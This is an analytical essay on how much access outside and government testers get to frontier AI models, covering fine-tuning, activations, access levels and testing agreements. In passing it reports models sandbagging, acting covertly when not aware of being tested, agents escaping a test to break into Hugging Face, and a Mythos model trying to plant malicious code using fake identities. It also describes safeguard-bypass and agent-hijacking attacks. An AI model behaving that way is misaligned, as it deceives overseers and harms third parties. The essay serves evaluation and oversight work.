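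$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{old}}}$$

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 2 million ways to change one token in a 20-token string. Instead of trying them one by one, a tester with gradients can rank them all after one calculation and then run only the most promising few hundred.

This is a big saving, but it doesn't make prompt attacks as revealing as fine-tuning. Che and colleagues used five prompt attacks, two of which relied on gradients, and even the best of the five rarely beat fine-tuning. Ordinary customers of a closed model don't have its gradients, so a tester who does may find weaknesses that no customer would. For the same reason, a failed attack that used gradients is better evidence that the safeguards will hold than a failed attack that didn't.

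A custom training objective lets the tester choose what the loss measures. Fine-tuning through an interface often means imitating examples, which is awkward if nobody can write good ones. With hacking tasks, software can check whether the model succeeded, so the tester can train for success directly:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}[R]$$

where $R$ is 1 if the model solves the task and 0 if it fails. This could get around the shortage of worked examples for the strongest models. However, it needs far more computing than a few steps of imitation, and a model that fails every attempt, by choice or otherwise, never earns a reward to learn from. Charnock and colleagues expect custom objectives to help testers find hidden abilities, but there is little direct evidence of how much they add to ordinary fine-tuning.

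### A copy of the weights

Holding the weights adds no important technique to this list, but it makes the tester more independent. The tester can keep the questions secret, repeat a test years later with better tools, and continue testing even if relations with the company sour. The tester also knows which model produced the answers, while someone working through a company's server has to trust that they came from the right model and the right prompt.

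Activations could partly replace that trust. In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues simulated a dishonest developer who answered some queries with a model's response to a different input. A detector that saw only the final answers scored 0.50, no better than guessing, however many queries it had. Adding the model's raw score and internal activations raised this by about 0.19 on average. The models were tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the simulated developer didn't try to fake the activations, so the result shows only that the idea is worth testing on a large model.

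### Do the results hold for closed frontier models?

The experiments used models smaller than today's frontier models, and most involved artificial concealment. Che and colleagues worked with one 8-billion-weight model and its descendants. UK AISI's contest used models trained directly to underperform. Taylor and colleagues warn that models like these may be easier to unlock than ones that develop their own reason to sandbag. They also say that a model that reasons about its strategy could be easier to catch, or harder if it actively resists.

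Token probabilities are the most likely to work on closed models, because the arithmetic is the same for any language model and Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on Anthropic's Claude models. There is also some direct evidence for fine-tuning. Che and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which ten training examples broke the safeguards of GPT-3.5, a closed OpenAI model. However, that model is old, and the experiment tested overcoming refusals rather than finding hidden abilities. Probes are the most doubtful, because they transfer poorly even between two kinds of lie in the same model.

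How much fine-tuning adds also depends on what the tester already has. A helpful-only model already provides part of what fine-tuning would achieve. The large gains in the unlearning experiments came from models trained to suppress the knowledge being tested. If a developer instead leaves dangerous material out of the training data altogether, a few steps of fine-tuning may recover little. The case for fine-tuning is strongest when the developer has used unlearning, when the tester suspects sandbagging, or when attackers could train the model themselves.

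Only access to closed frontier models would settle these questions. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model, although developers had sometimes let outsiders fine-tune models or read token probabilities.

The closest arrangement since then is a set of pilots at OpenAI. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups that would work in a secure environment on the company's premises: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, is sending six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will look at training, evaluations and internal use under "scoped rules of access". Goodfire specialises in activations, so its pilot may well involve white-box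 work, but it is unclear how much of the models' internals it can access.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outsiders "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilots appear much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the partners credible but agrees that the programme falls short of the promise. Goodfire's independence is also open to question, because Anthropic has backed it and, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI considered buying it.

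There is still no clear public case of an outside tester with full white-box access to a closed frontier model. Such access would plausibly uncover more, and the open-weight experiments support this, but nobody outside the companies has shown how much more it would uncover in the models governments worry about most.

### Information about training and safeguards

Developers can also give testers information about a model, in more or less detail. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company might list the dangerous topics it excluded from the training data, estimate how much material its filters missed, or let testers search the data.

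Information about safeguards probably saves testers the most time. A tester who knows which filters exist, how they fit together and what score triggers a block can start with the likely gaps. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government testers such details, including known weaknesses and the scores that filters assigned to particular prompts.

Training data can explain why a model behaves as it does. Ai2, a nonprofit, publishes its models along with the data and code used to build them. It reports that Goodfire used these materials to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and then test targeted fixes. Querying the model alone would not have identified those examples. The leading developers keep this material private, so outsiders can't easily do the same with their models.

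In an earlier contest that Goyal and colleagues cite, a team with a model's weights and training data found an objective that its makers had hidden in it, but a team that could only query the model did not. Because the first team had both, the result doesn't show how much the weights and the data each contributed.

Internal test results help evaluators check a company's claims. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says it saw a draft of an internal review and five passages left out of the public version, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce staff will examine the tests themselves, to see how well they capture deception, manipulation and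 reward hacking.

Testing a finished model misses some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that severe loss of control could happen while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Whether anyone would notice depends on how much of that use the company monitors and how it responds to warnings. A tester who had the weights but knew nothing about the company couldn't find this out. The point is fair, though Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it wants to do this work.

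Information is still a poor substitute for access to the model. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, which could be very hard to find by querying, even for a tester with the full training data. Testers also need time to read what they receive, so extensive documentation is of little use in a one-week test. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company provided both access to its most capable internal models, with their full written reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI.

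METR had less access when it investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, and couldn't query the main model involved. They could therefore study what the agents had done, but not test how readily that model would do it again.

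## Which safety questions need which level of access?

How much access a tester needs depends on the safety question, and often on whether the answer turns out to be yes or no. A tester can prove that a model has a dangerous ability by querying a version without safeguards. To find out what customers or people who steal the model could train it to do, the tester needs to be able to fine-tune it. Fine-tuning the model and examining its activations can both help a tester investigate whether it is hiding something, but no amount of access yet lets a tester rule that out.

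### The AL1 to AL3 scale

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed a three-level scale. Each level covers access to the model, information about it and time for testing, and includes everything in the level before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries to the model, earlier checkpoints and a helpful-only version; written reasoning; filters on or off | Unfiltered fine-tuning; token probabilities; control over how the software picks tokens; filters' responses | Activations and gradients; custom training objectives; direct use of the filters |
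| Information | The developer's standing instructions to the model; topics in the training data; how the filters work and perform; brief statements about internal tests | Settings of the deployed product; detailed methods of internal tests | Breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports; filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
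| Suggested for | Minor updates; models that pose little systemic risk | Models with a significant jump in ability | Models with a large jump, when the release decision depends on the results |

The suggested uses of AL2 and AL3 overlap. A government would presumably want its results to affect the release decision whenever a model's abilities increase sharply, which would put most of the important tests in AL3. Yet Charnock and colleagues regard AL3 as experimental and only AL2 as "clearly within reach" for companies today.

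Some testers have had less than AL1 access. The paper calls AL1's time allowance minimal, but outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which is too short to meet AL1 even for a tester with all its permissions.

Charnock and colleagues based the levels on published practice, conversations with experts and the wording of the EU's Code of Practice. The levels therefore describe well how much access a company gives. They don't establish that a given level is enough to answer a given safety question, which the researchers leave to later work.

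### What testers and researchers say they need

AEF-1, a 2025 standard by Stosz and colleagues for the AI Evaluator Forum, bases the level of access on the question being evaluated. According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". For example, it recommends fine-tuning access when a model's users can fine-tune it.

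SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped develop AEF-1, says it applies the standard by asking for versions without filters or safety training, and by disclosing which versions it had and for how long. If it thinks its access was insufficient, it says so in its public report. The duty to report this may be the most useful part of AEF-1, because a reader who knows only that a tester had "AL1" can't tell whether that was enough. But "sufficient" is a matter of judgement, so a company can't easily work out in advance what it has to build.

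Besides control over a model's safeguards, UK AISI asks for fine-tuning through an interface and regular technical discussions with the company's staff. The fine-tuning request falls under AL2.

For an earlier study, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) examined 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. They found that querying a model was enough for many evaluations at the time, but might not be for future models. Five of the 15 papers on evaluation relied only on a developer's interface, compared with one of the other 51. Research on how models work internally needed almost every kind of access.

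The access researchers used in 2023 is an imperfect guide to what they needed, because they could use only what was available to them. Seven of the 12 interviewees, all of them academics, said that a lack of access could determine whether they pursued a project.

Lack of information also led researchers to wrong conclusions. One attributed a model's behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the model had received no such training.

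Bucknall and Trager recommended measures that the AL1 to AL3 scale omits, including a promise to keep old models available after newer ones come out and access to related models of different sizes, which helps researchers see when an ability emerges.

### Matching questions to access

The experiments on querying, fine-tuning and activations support some matches between questions and access better than others.

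| Question | Least access that can answer it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model help a novice do serious harm? | AL1: a helpful-only version with tools and a large budget, ideally in a study with real novices | Experiment for "yes"; judgement for "no" |
| Do the safeguards hold? | AL1: the public version, with filters that the tester can switch off one at a time | Experiment for finding a way through; judgement that none exists |
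| What could a user do with fine-tuning rights? | AL2: at least the same fine-tuning that users get | Experiment, mostly on small open-weight models |
| What could a thief do with the weights? | AL3: custom training with plenty of time and computing | Judgement |
| Does the model sandbag? | AL2 to recover hidden ability; AL3 to look for signs of intent | Experiment, on models that researchers trained to sandbag |
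| Does the model hide a backdoor? | AL3, which still can't rule one out | Theory and judgement |
| Is the developer's own safety claim correct? | AL1 for claims about visible behaviour; up to AL3's internal reports for the rest | Experiment for visible behaviour; judgement for the rest |

The table covers access to the model and information about it. For several of these questions, 20 working days may be too short.

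If the developer has used unlearning to suppress dangerous knowledge, a "no" in the first row would need AL2.

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) also argue that behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability, but not that it has no hidden objective, because a model that hides something throughout a test produces the same record as a model with nothing to hide. They think claims of the second kind require evidence from inside the model, but concede that the methods for reading that evidence aren't yet mature enough to settle them.

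There is also a mathematical limit on finding backdoors by querying a model. Suppose a tester runs $m$ tests, each with probability $\varepsilon$ of triggering the hidden behaviour. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that querying can't establish whether the model is safe when $m\varepsilon$ is around one or less. If one test prompt in a million contains the trigger, 100,000 tests give $m\varepsilon = 0.1$, and the tester has less than a 10% chance of seeing the behaviour even once. Someone who plants a backdoor can make $\varepsilon$ tiny by choosing an obscure phrase as the trigger. The paper also proves that reading a model's internals can get past this limit. In practice, though, the lie detectors that Goyal and colleagues tested did much worse on new kinds of lie, so the table lists this row as theory and judgement.

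Testers may need even deeper access to evaluate a model that recognises tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. The model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed thoughts about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such thoughts. Testers can't edit a model's reasoning through ordinary queries, and this ability isn't listed under any of the three access levels.

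Testers who read a model's reasoning without editing it can miss a lot. In Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, the model's internals showed unspoken recognition of a test in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in only 0.8%. Apollo Research therefore wants testers to get activations by default whenever they have reason to suspect sandbagging or test recognition. That would make part of AL3 the minimum access for these questions.

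No tester can fully reproduce what a thief could do with a stolen model. NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, a US government report, mentions access that would simulate what a malicious actor would have after such a theft. AL3 provides the right tools for this, but a thief can keep training the model for months and use techniques that nobody has invented yet. Test results should therefore be treated as the minimum a thief could achieve.

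The access needed for the last row depends on what the developer has claimed. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) found 56 safety claims on mental health, violence and bias in the safety reports for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Outsiders could test only 29 of them by prompting. Most of the others concerned the models' internal workings or tests that outsiders couldn't reproduce.

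Moshood and colleagues then reworded harmful prompts to see whether the models would still refuse. Software flagged 312 cases in which a model refused the original but seemed to answer the new version, and human reviewers confirmed 19 of them. Those 19 cases counted against six of the nine claims the researchers could test this way, though some fit the claims only loosely. For example, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.8 gave no unfair or stereotyped answers on one bias test, and the researchers counted a list of slurs as a counterexample even though it was given in reply to a different kind of prompt.

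### How time trades against depth

A tester in a hurry might have trusted the software and reported 16 times too many failures. Charnock and colleagues write that testers with one to three weeks can usually find only obvious weaknesses, using existing tools and public tests. These testers rarely have time to build a scaffold for the new model or repeat a test that went wrong.

Lengthening a test window increases testing time by a larger proportion, because set-up takes about the same time however long the window is. Suppose set-up takes six days, each run takes two hours, and the company allows ten runs at once. A ten-day window leaves four days for testing, or 480 runs. A window of 20 working days, or 28 calendar days, leaves 22 days for testing, or 2,640 runs. If the model doesn't misbehave in any run, the tester can rule out rates above about 1 in 160 in the first case and about 1 in 880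 in the second, with 95% confidence. Making the window 2.8 times as long therefore reduces this limit by a factor of 5.5.

Token probabilities and details of the filters can make up for some of the lost time, although token probabilities help much less with a hacking run of hundreds of steps.

Charnock and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the parts of access "do not appear to be substitutable". If testers already have a method that works, more time or information can make their answer more precise, but it can't replace a missing method, such as one for finding backdoors. Deeper access also helps little if testers don't have time to use it.

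Long testing windows have drawbacks too, because they take up the company's staff time and can delay a release. The company may also keep changing the model during testing and release a version that differs from the one the government tested.

### An example with ten days

Suppose a company's new model is much better at hacking than its predecessor, and the company gives a government tester ten days with it before release. The tester has two practice targets, an office network and the control system of a power station.

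With AL1's permissions, the tester gives a helpful-only version tools and a large token budget. It breaks into the office network in 3 of 10 runs and never into the control system. The first result proves the ability, and the report can say so: "Without safeguards, the model broke into our practice office network in 3 of 10 runs." The second result is much weaker. With no successes in ten runs, the highest success rate that the tester can't rule out with 95% confidence is

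$$1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

The model might succeed a quarter of the time even though it failed in all 10 runs, so the report shouldn't say that it can't break into control systems. It could say, "The model did not break into the control system in 10 runs of up to 50 million tokens. It was still getting further as we raised the limit, so a higher limit might change this result." Likewise, if two experts found no way past the filters in three days, the report should say that rather than call the filters robust.

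With AL2's permissions, the tester can fine-tune the model on a few dozen worked solutions to other hacking tasks. If the model then breaks into the control system in 6 of 10 runs, the tester could report that result and warn that anyone who can fine-tune the model may be able to do the same. The danger is much the same whether or not the model had been sandbagging. If the model still fails every time, the tester could report that brief fine-tuning revealed no further ability. That would make simple sandbagging less likely, but it would be weak evidence of what a thief could do with the model in six months.

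Ten days is too little time to make much use of AL3. The UK AISI team that looked for sandbagging in five models ran out of time after the equivalent of nearly four people working full time for eight working days. A tester who already had a probe for test recognition could still suppress the signal it detects and repeat the runs. If nothing changed, the tester could report that suppressing signs of test recognition did not change the model's success rate, but not that the model doesn't sandbag.

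With only ten days, this tester should probably ask for fine-tuning access and a high rate limit before asking for activations. An early checkpoint would let the tester debug the scaffold before the ten days began.

At every access level, the report should include which version the government tested, how long the testing took, its budget, and how missing access affected the government's judgement. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends giving readers enough information to assess a test's quality and limits, and to repeat it where feasible. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that findings should be published with their assumptions and expire when those assumptions no longer hold. In this example, the AL1 findings would be out of date as soon as the company let customers fine-tune the model.

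### Fixed levels and box-ticking

A tester could have everything on the AL2 list and still be unable to answer the main safety question. If the concern is that the model recognises tests, for example, the tester may need to edit the model's reasoning, which isn't on the list. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that it may be difficult to anticipate every form of access an evaluator will need. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that audits could become a "checkbox exercise" and argues that access should be proportional to an audit's scope and the confidence it is meant to provide. Its own four-level scale grades how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions, rather than how much access auditors have. At the lowest level, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, which isn't feasible yet, they can rule out serious deception by the company.

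Charnock and colleagues reply that their levels are descriptive and will need updating as risks and methods change. They encourage companies to use the underlying list as a "menu", and say that a company needn't provide the same level for every part of access or every model. This largely answers the complaint about rigidity, but if a company provides some AL2 items and skips others, people can no longer learn much from the label "AL2". The company also still chooses which items to provide.

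The industry also prefers flexible wording. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommends "fit-for-purpose" assessments "where appropriate" in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). That is reasonable, but a developer could easily agree to it and still give little access. Common labels for levels of access would at least make developers' promises comparable, but RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, a summary of an expert meeting at the British defence think tank, says there is "still no shared operational definition of access".

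Apollo Research proposes that outside testers get access equivalent to whatever a company's own testers relied on, unless the company can show that the outsiders don't need it. Because this rule doesn't depend on a fixed list, it would cover new testing methods as companies adopt them. But outsiders would have to know what the internal testers used, and a company that never fine-tuned its model to look for hidden abilities wouldn't have to let anyone else try.

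## What access have developers given governments, and on what terms?

Developers have given government testers models without refusal training, unreleased versions of their filters, and confidential details of how those filters work. The agreements are voluntary, and their terms are mostly secret. Much of what the public knows about the tests comes from the developers.

### The promises of 2023

The first public promise came in June, when Sunak (2023) announced in *PM London Tech Week speech* that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access" to models for research and safety. He gave no dates or details. A company could have kept this promise by giving British researchers priority access on the day it released a model, which would have been too late to affect the release.

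That November ten companies, including those three, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, took part in a session on testing at the Bletchley Park summit. The UK government wrote in its summary that countries and companies had agreed to "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. The text from the session, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is weaker. The participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together, and acknowledged that tests should happen both before and after release. No company committed to handing over a particular model. The text also gives each government a role in testing models developed in its own country. This didn't help Britain much, because most of the ten companies are American.

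These vague promises still led to a lot of testing. By October 2025 UK AISI had tested over 30 models, according to a written answer to Parliament from the minister for AI (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*).

### What the agreements promise

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Such memoranda record what the parties intend to do, often without legal force. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements set up a framework for access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

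SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute* quotes Sam Altman as saying it was important that this "happens at the national level". That same week, California's legislature passed an AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed. Federal testing probably appealed to OpenAI partly as an alternative to state rules.

The American centre, by then called CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the centre had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit new instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI plan. NIST doesn't say what changed, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI and Anthropic now give more access than in 2024, or less. Neither the 2024 announcement nor the 2026 one names Meta.

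According to the 2026 announcement, developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Specialists from across the government can take part in the testing, and the agreements allow it to happen in classified environments. A company that signs with a civilian standards agency may therefore also be giving other parts of the government access to its model. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

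The UK government has published the full text of three memoranda with developers, which mostly cover matters other than testing models. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) has one paragraph on work with UK AISI, alongside plans for public services, supply chains and start-ups. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) commits the two sides to work on understanding and reducing security risks, which "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with the institute. Only the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) promises access to models, giving UK AISI "priority technical access" for 36 months, along with information about signs that AI progress is accelerating.

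| Date | Parties | Access to models promised in public |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | UK with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic | "Early or priority access" |
| August 2024 | US AI Safety Institute with OpenAI and Anthropic | Major new models, before and after release |
| February 2025 | UK with Anthropic | None specified |
| July 2025 | UK with OpenAI | None specified |
| December 2025 | UK with Google DeepMind | "Priority technical access" to frontier models |
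| May 2026 | CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Evaluation before and after release |

None of these public texts sets a minimum testing time or promises any particular kind of access, such as fine-tuning or access to activations. All three British memoranda say they are voluntary and not legally binding.

Google's memorandum followed a dispute over whether the company had kept an earlier promise. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and shared it with UK AISI only afterwards. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (Nolan, 2025) reported that 60 lawmakers signed an open letter in August accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments. The letter concerned safety information that Google had failed to publish with the model. Google gave the institute its next major model, Gemini 3, before release, and signed the memorandum in December. Public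 pressure may have helped, though Google had been working with the institute for about two years by then.

### What remains secret

The British government won't say which models it has been allowed to test. In January 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether UK AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had received Gemini 3. Narayan replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the government doesn't give a "running commentary" on this because of commercial and security sensitivities. In August 2026, Sandle reported for Reuters that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google "and others" give the institute models before release.

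This secrecy is a problem even if every test is excellent. When the institute publishes nothing about a model, the public can't tell whether it found nothing worrying, found something and kept it confidential, or never had access to the model. A company can therefore often avoid a test without anyone outside noticing.

The United States has gone further and kept a testing framework secret. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, called for a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models before release. The White House announced on 1 August that the framework was complete, but wouldn't disclose its contents or the companies taking part. A week later the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked several agencies for the text, the list of companies and the legal basis. Its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) argues that the public can't judge whether the government treats companies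 fairly without this information, particularly when some of the companies may be political donors.

Protect Democracy then sued, and the two sides reached an agreement in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration still declined in November to produce key documents. Trump had also asked AI companies in September to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reported that his administration hadn't explained how it would check whether they did.

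### The joint tests of 2024

The best public record of government testing before a model's release is from late 2024. The British and American institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. Each institute ran its own tests, and they published joint reports two to four weeks after the models came out. The tests of both models covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development. The Claude tests also covered the model's built-in safeguards, which the testers routinely got past.

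The American and British teams got different results on these models, which are now long obsolete. On 40 public hacking challenges, the American team found that Claude solved 32.5% and the best comparison model 35%, a difference of one challenge, while o1 solved 45%, well ahead of the others. The British team used 47 challenges, most of which it had written itself. At the level it called "apprentice", o1 solved 36% and the best comparison model 46%. The two institutes therefore had conflicting evidence about whether o1 was unusually good at hacking. A government with only one set of results could easily have been too confident in them.

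The institutes wrote that they had limited time and resources, and that readers shouldn't treat the findings as a verdict on whether either model was safe to release. Few later tests have given the public as much information as those reports, which included scores, comparison models and the institutes' own caveats.

### The safeguard work of 2025

In 2025 the two institutes got much more access, this time mainly to study safeguards. UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Because the work wasn't tied to a single launch, the testers could find a weakness, wait for OpenAI to fix it and attack again.

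OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists in unusual detail what the British testers received. They had unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models and OpenAI's internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse. They could also read the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. OpenAI switched off individual protections on request and stopped its system from banning the testers' accounts. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special versions of its systems to follow up on the testers' findings.

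UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed its software, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its filters. Some of the most useful findings came from testing the whole product, because harmful material could sometimes pass through without reaching the filters, which a tester who studied only the filters would have missed.

By the end, an attack needed sophisticated techniques to get past the full system and work across many dangerous requests. Developing such an attack also set off the monitors many times, so an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finishing. This is good evidence that the safeguards improved, but it doesn't show that they would stop an attacker who spread the work over many accounts. OpenAI also doesn't report success rates from before and after the changes.

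The American team tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, which can use a computer on a customer's behalf. The team used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version. It found two new vulnerabilities, which at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. When the team combined them with an attack on the AI model itself, it got past those protections about half the time. A successful attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the customer on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

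Anthropic gave the US and UK governments similar help with testing its filters. According to *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), testers attacked several versions of the filters before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They could start with an unprotected model and add protections step by step. They could also see the score a filter gave each attempt. The teams were in contact every day at critical times.

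The testers found several ways to disguise harmful requests so that the early filters missed them. One attack exposed a weakness so general that Anthropic redesigned the system rather than blocking each attack separately. The testers also built software that improves attacks automatically, and used it to turn a mediocre attack into one that worked across many requests.

On Charnock and colleagues' scale, this work combined AL1 access to the models with some AL2 and AL3 information about the filters. Neither company mentions fine-tuning, token probabilities or activations. Companies have a strong reason to give governments generous access to their filters, because every weakness a government finds for free helps them improve a product they sell. They have less to gain from a deep search for hidden abilities in the model, which could delay a release or alarm customers.

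These accounts also come mostly from the companies. In a short note published the same day, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, UK AISI confirmed that it had received non-public tools and details of the safeguards. The note refers readers to the two companies' websites for the findings. The companies had an interest in presenting the work as a success, although inventing findings would have been risky because two governments could have contradicted them.

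### Short tests and a serious incident

Tests of whole models before release have usually been much shorter than the safeguard work at OpenAI, which went on for over three months. Outside testers had about a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in autumn 2025. A government may therefore have very little time with each new model, even if it appears to have a close relationship with the company.

In 2026 UK AISI tested Anthropic's more capable Mythos models. For its cyber tests with Claude Mythos 5, the institute switched on internet access and turned off the company's cyber safeguards. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that staff then found 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them involving Mythos 5, across 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake identities to persuade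 the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer rejected the code, and investigators found no harm outside the test.

About 8% of the runs included an unauthorised action. A tester with ten runs would have had a 43% chance of seeing none. UK AISI said its set-up didn't reflect ordinary commercial use, so the 8% figure is weak evidence of how often customers would see such behaviour.

Anthropic said that both the security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed. It paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring. In a later Anthropic simulation, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the simulation doesn't predict behaviour in real use. The British findings may have contributed to the improvement, but Anthropic was also reviewing several incidents from its own tests.

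### What each side gets

Companies give governments access mainly to get expertise that is hard to hire. OpenAI and Anthropic both mention governments' knowledge of national security, and Anthropic also mentions intelligence analysis. A company can recruit skilled hackers, but it can't easily learn what a hostile state is trying to do. Government testing also adds credibility, since customers may well take it more seriously than the company's own tests. OpenAI writes that outside analysis "builds accountability and trust" in its systems.

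The companies may also hope for political benefits. Commerce Secretary Lutnick made the American centre industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI, which could save companies from dealing with many agencies separately. In Britain, the memoranda cover both safety research and possible work in schools, public services and data centres. Google's memorandum mentions a "Gemini for Government" offer. It also states that taking part will neither help nor harm the company's bids for contracts. This is a sensible protection against favouritism, but it also means that the government has given up an obvious way to reward companies that allow thorough testing.

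Access lets governments learn about new models early. The American agreements are meant to keep officials informed about AI capabilities and "the state of international AI competition", as well as to improve products. For Britain, which has few frontier developers, early access may be the only way to understand models that its citizens and enemies will soon use.

### The usual terms

The contracts for individual tests aren't public. Anthropic refers to its "respective agreements" with the two institutes, and the British memoranda allow separate binding agreements. Such agreements probably cover confidentiality, since OpenAI and Anthropic would be unlikely to describe their unfixed weaknesses to outsiders without legal protection. But none of the three memoranda mentions confidentiality, intellectual property or the right to publish test results.

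Companies need some control over what testers publish, because a report might give attackers a working method before the company has fixed the problem, or reveal trade secrets to competitors. In computer security, researchers usually tell the company first and publish later. All three organisations in the 2025 safeguard work followed this practice, releasing their accounts together after the main fixes. UK AISI says only that it aims to publish results "where possible".

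It matters who decides what can be published. The public loses nothing if a company can remove a dangerous recipe from a report. But if the company can also remove an embarrassing result, or delay the report until nobody uses the model, the test becomes much less useful to anyone except the company and the government. Outsiders don't know which of these powers UK AISI has agreed to give companies.

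Intellectual property terms could also prevent testers from reusing an attack developed on one company's filters against another's, if the contract treated the attack as the first company's secret. The public texts don't make clear whether such reuse is allowed. Google's separate research agreement with UK AISI is more open, at least for joint research. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes shared data and joint publications on monitoring models' written reasoning and on AI's economic effects.

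A company can withdraw from a non-binding memorandum without breaking the law, and Google's promise of 36 months doesn't change that. A company can also remain a partner while withholding a particular model from pre-release testing, as Anthropic did in September 2026 when it released Mythos 5.1 without letting UK AISI test it first. The Cabinet Office responded that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic.

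### The American halt to public reports

In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, according to several people familiar with the matter cited by the Wall Street Journal (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, so at least one of the companies it tests seems to think it is too weak.

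Governments can reasonably keep some results classified, since a detailed account of which model is best at finding a certain kind of weakness could help an attacker choose a tool. That doesn't justify withholding everything, because a government can publish which models it tested, for how long and with what general result, without describing an attack.

The halt is more worrying because of the informal reporting line to the White House. If White House officials softened a finding, outsiders would have no published report to compare with the company's claims or with British results. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but the centre has lost its permanent director and its public reports in the same year, and both had made interference easier to notice. ABC News reports that the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

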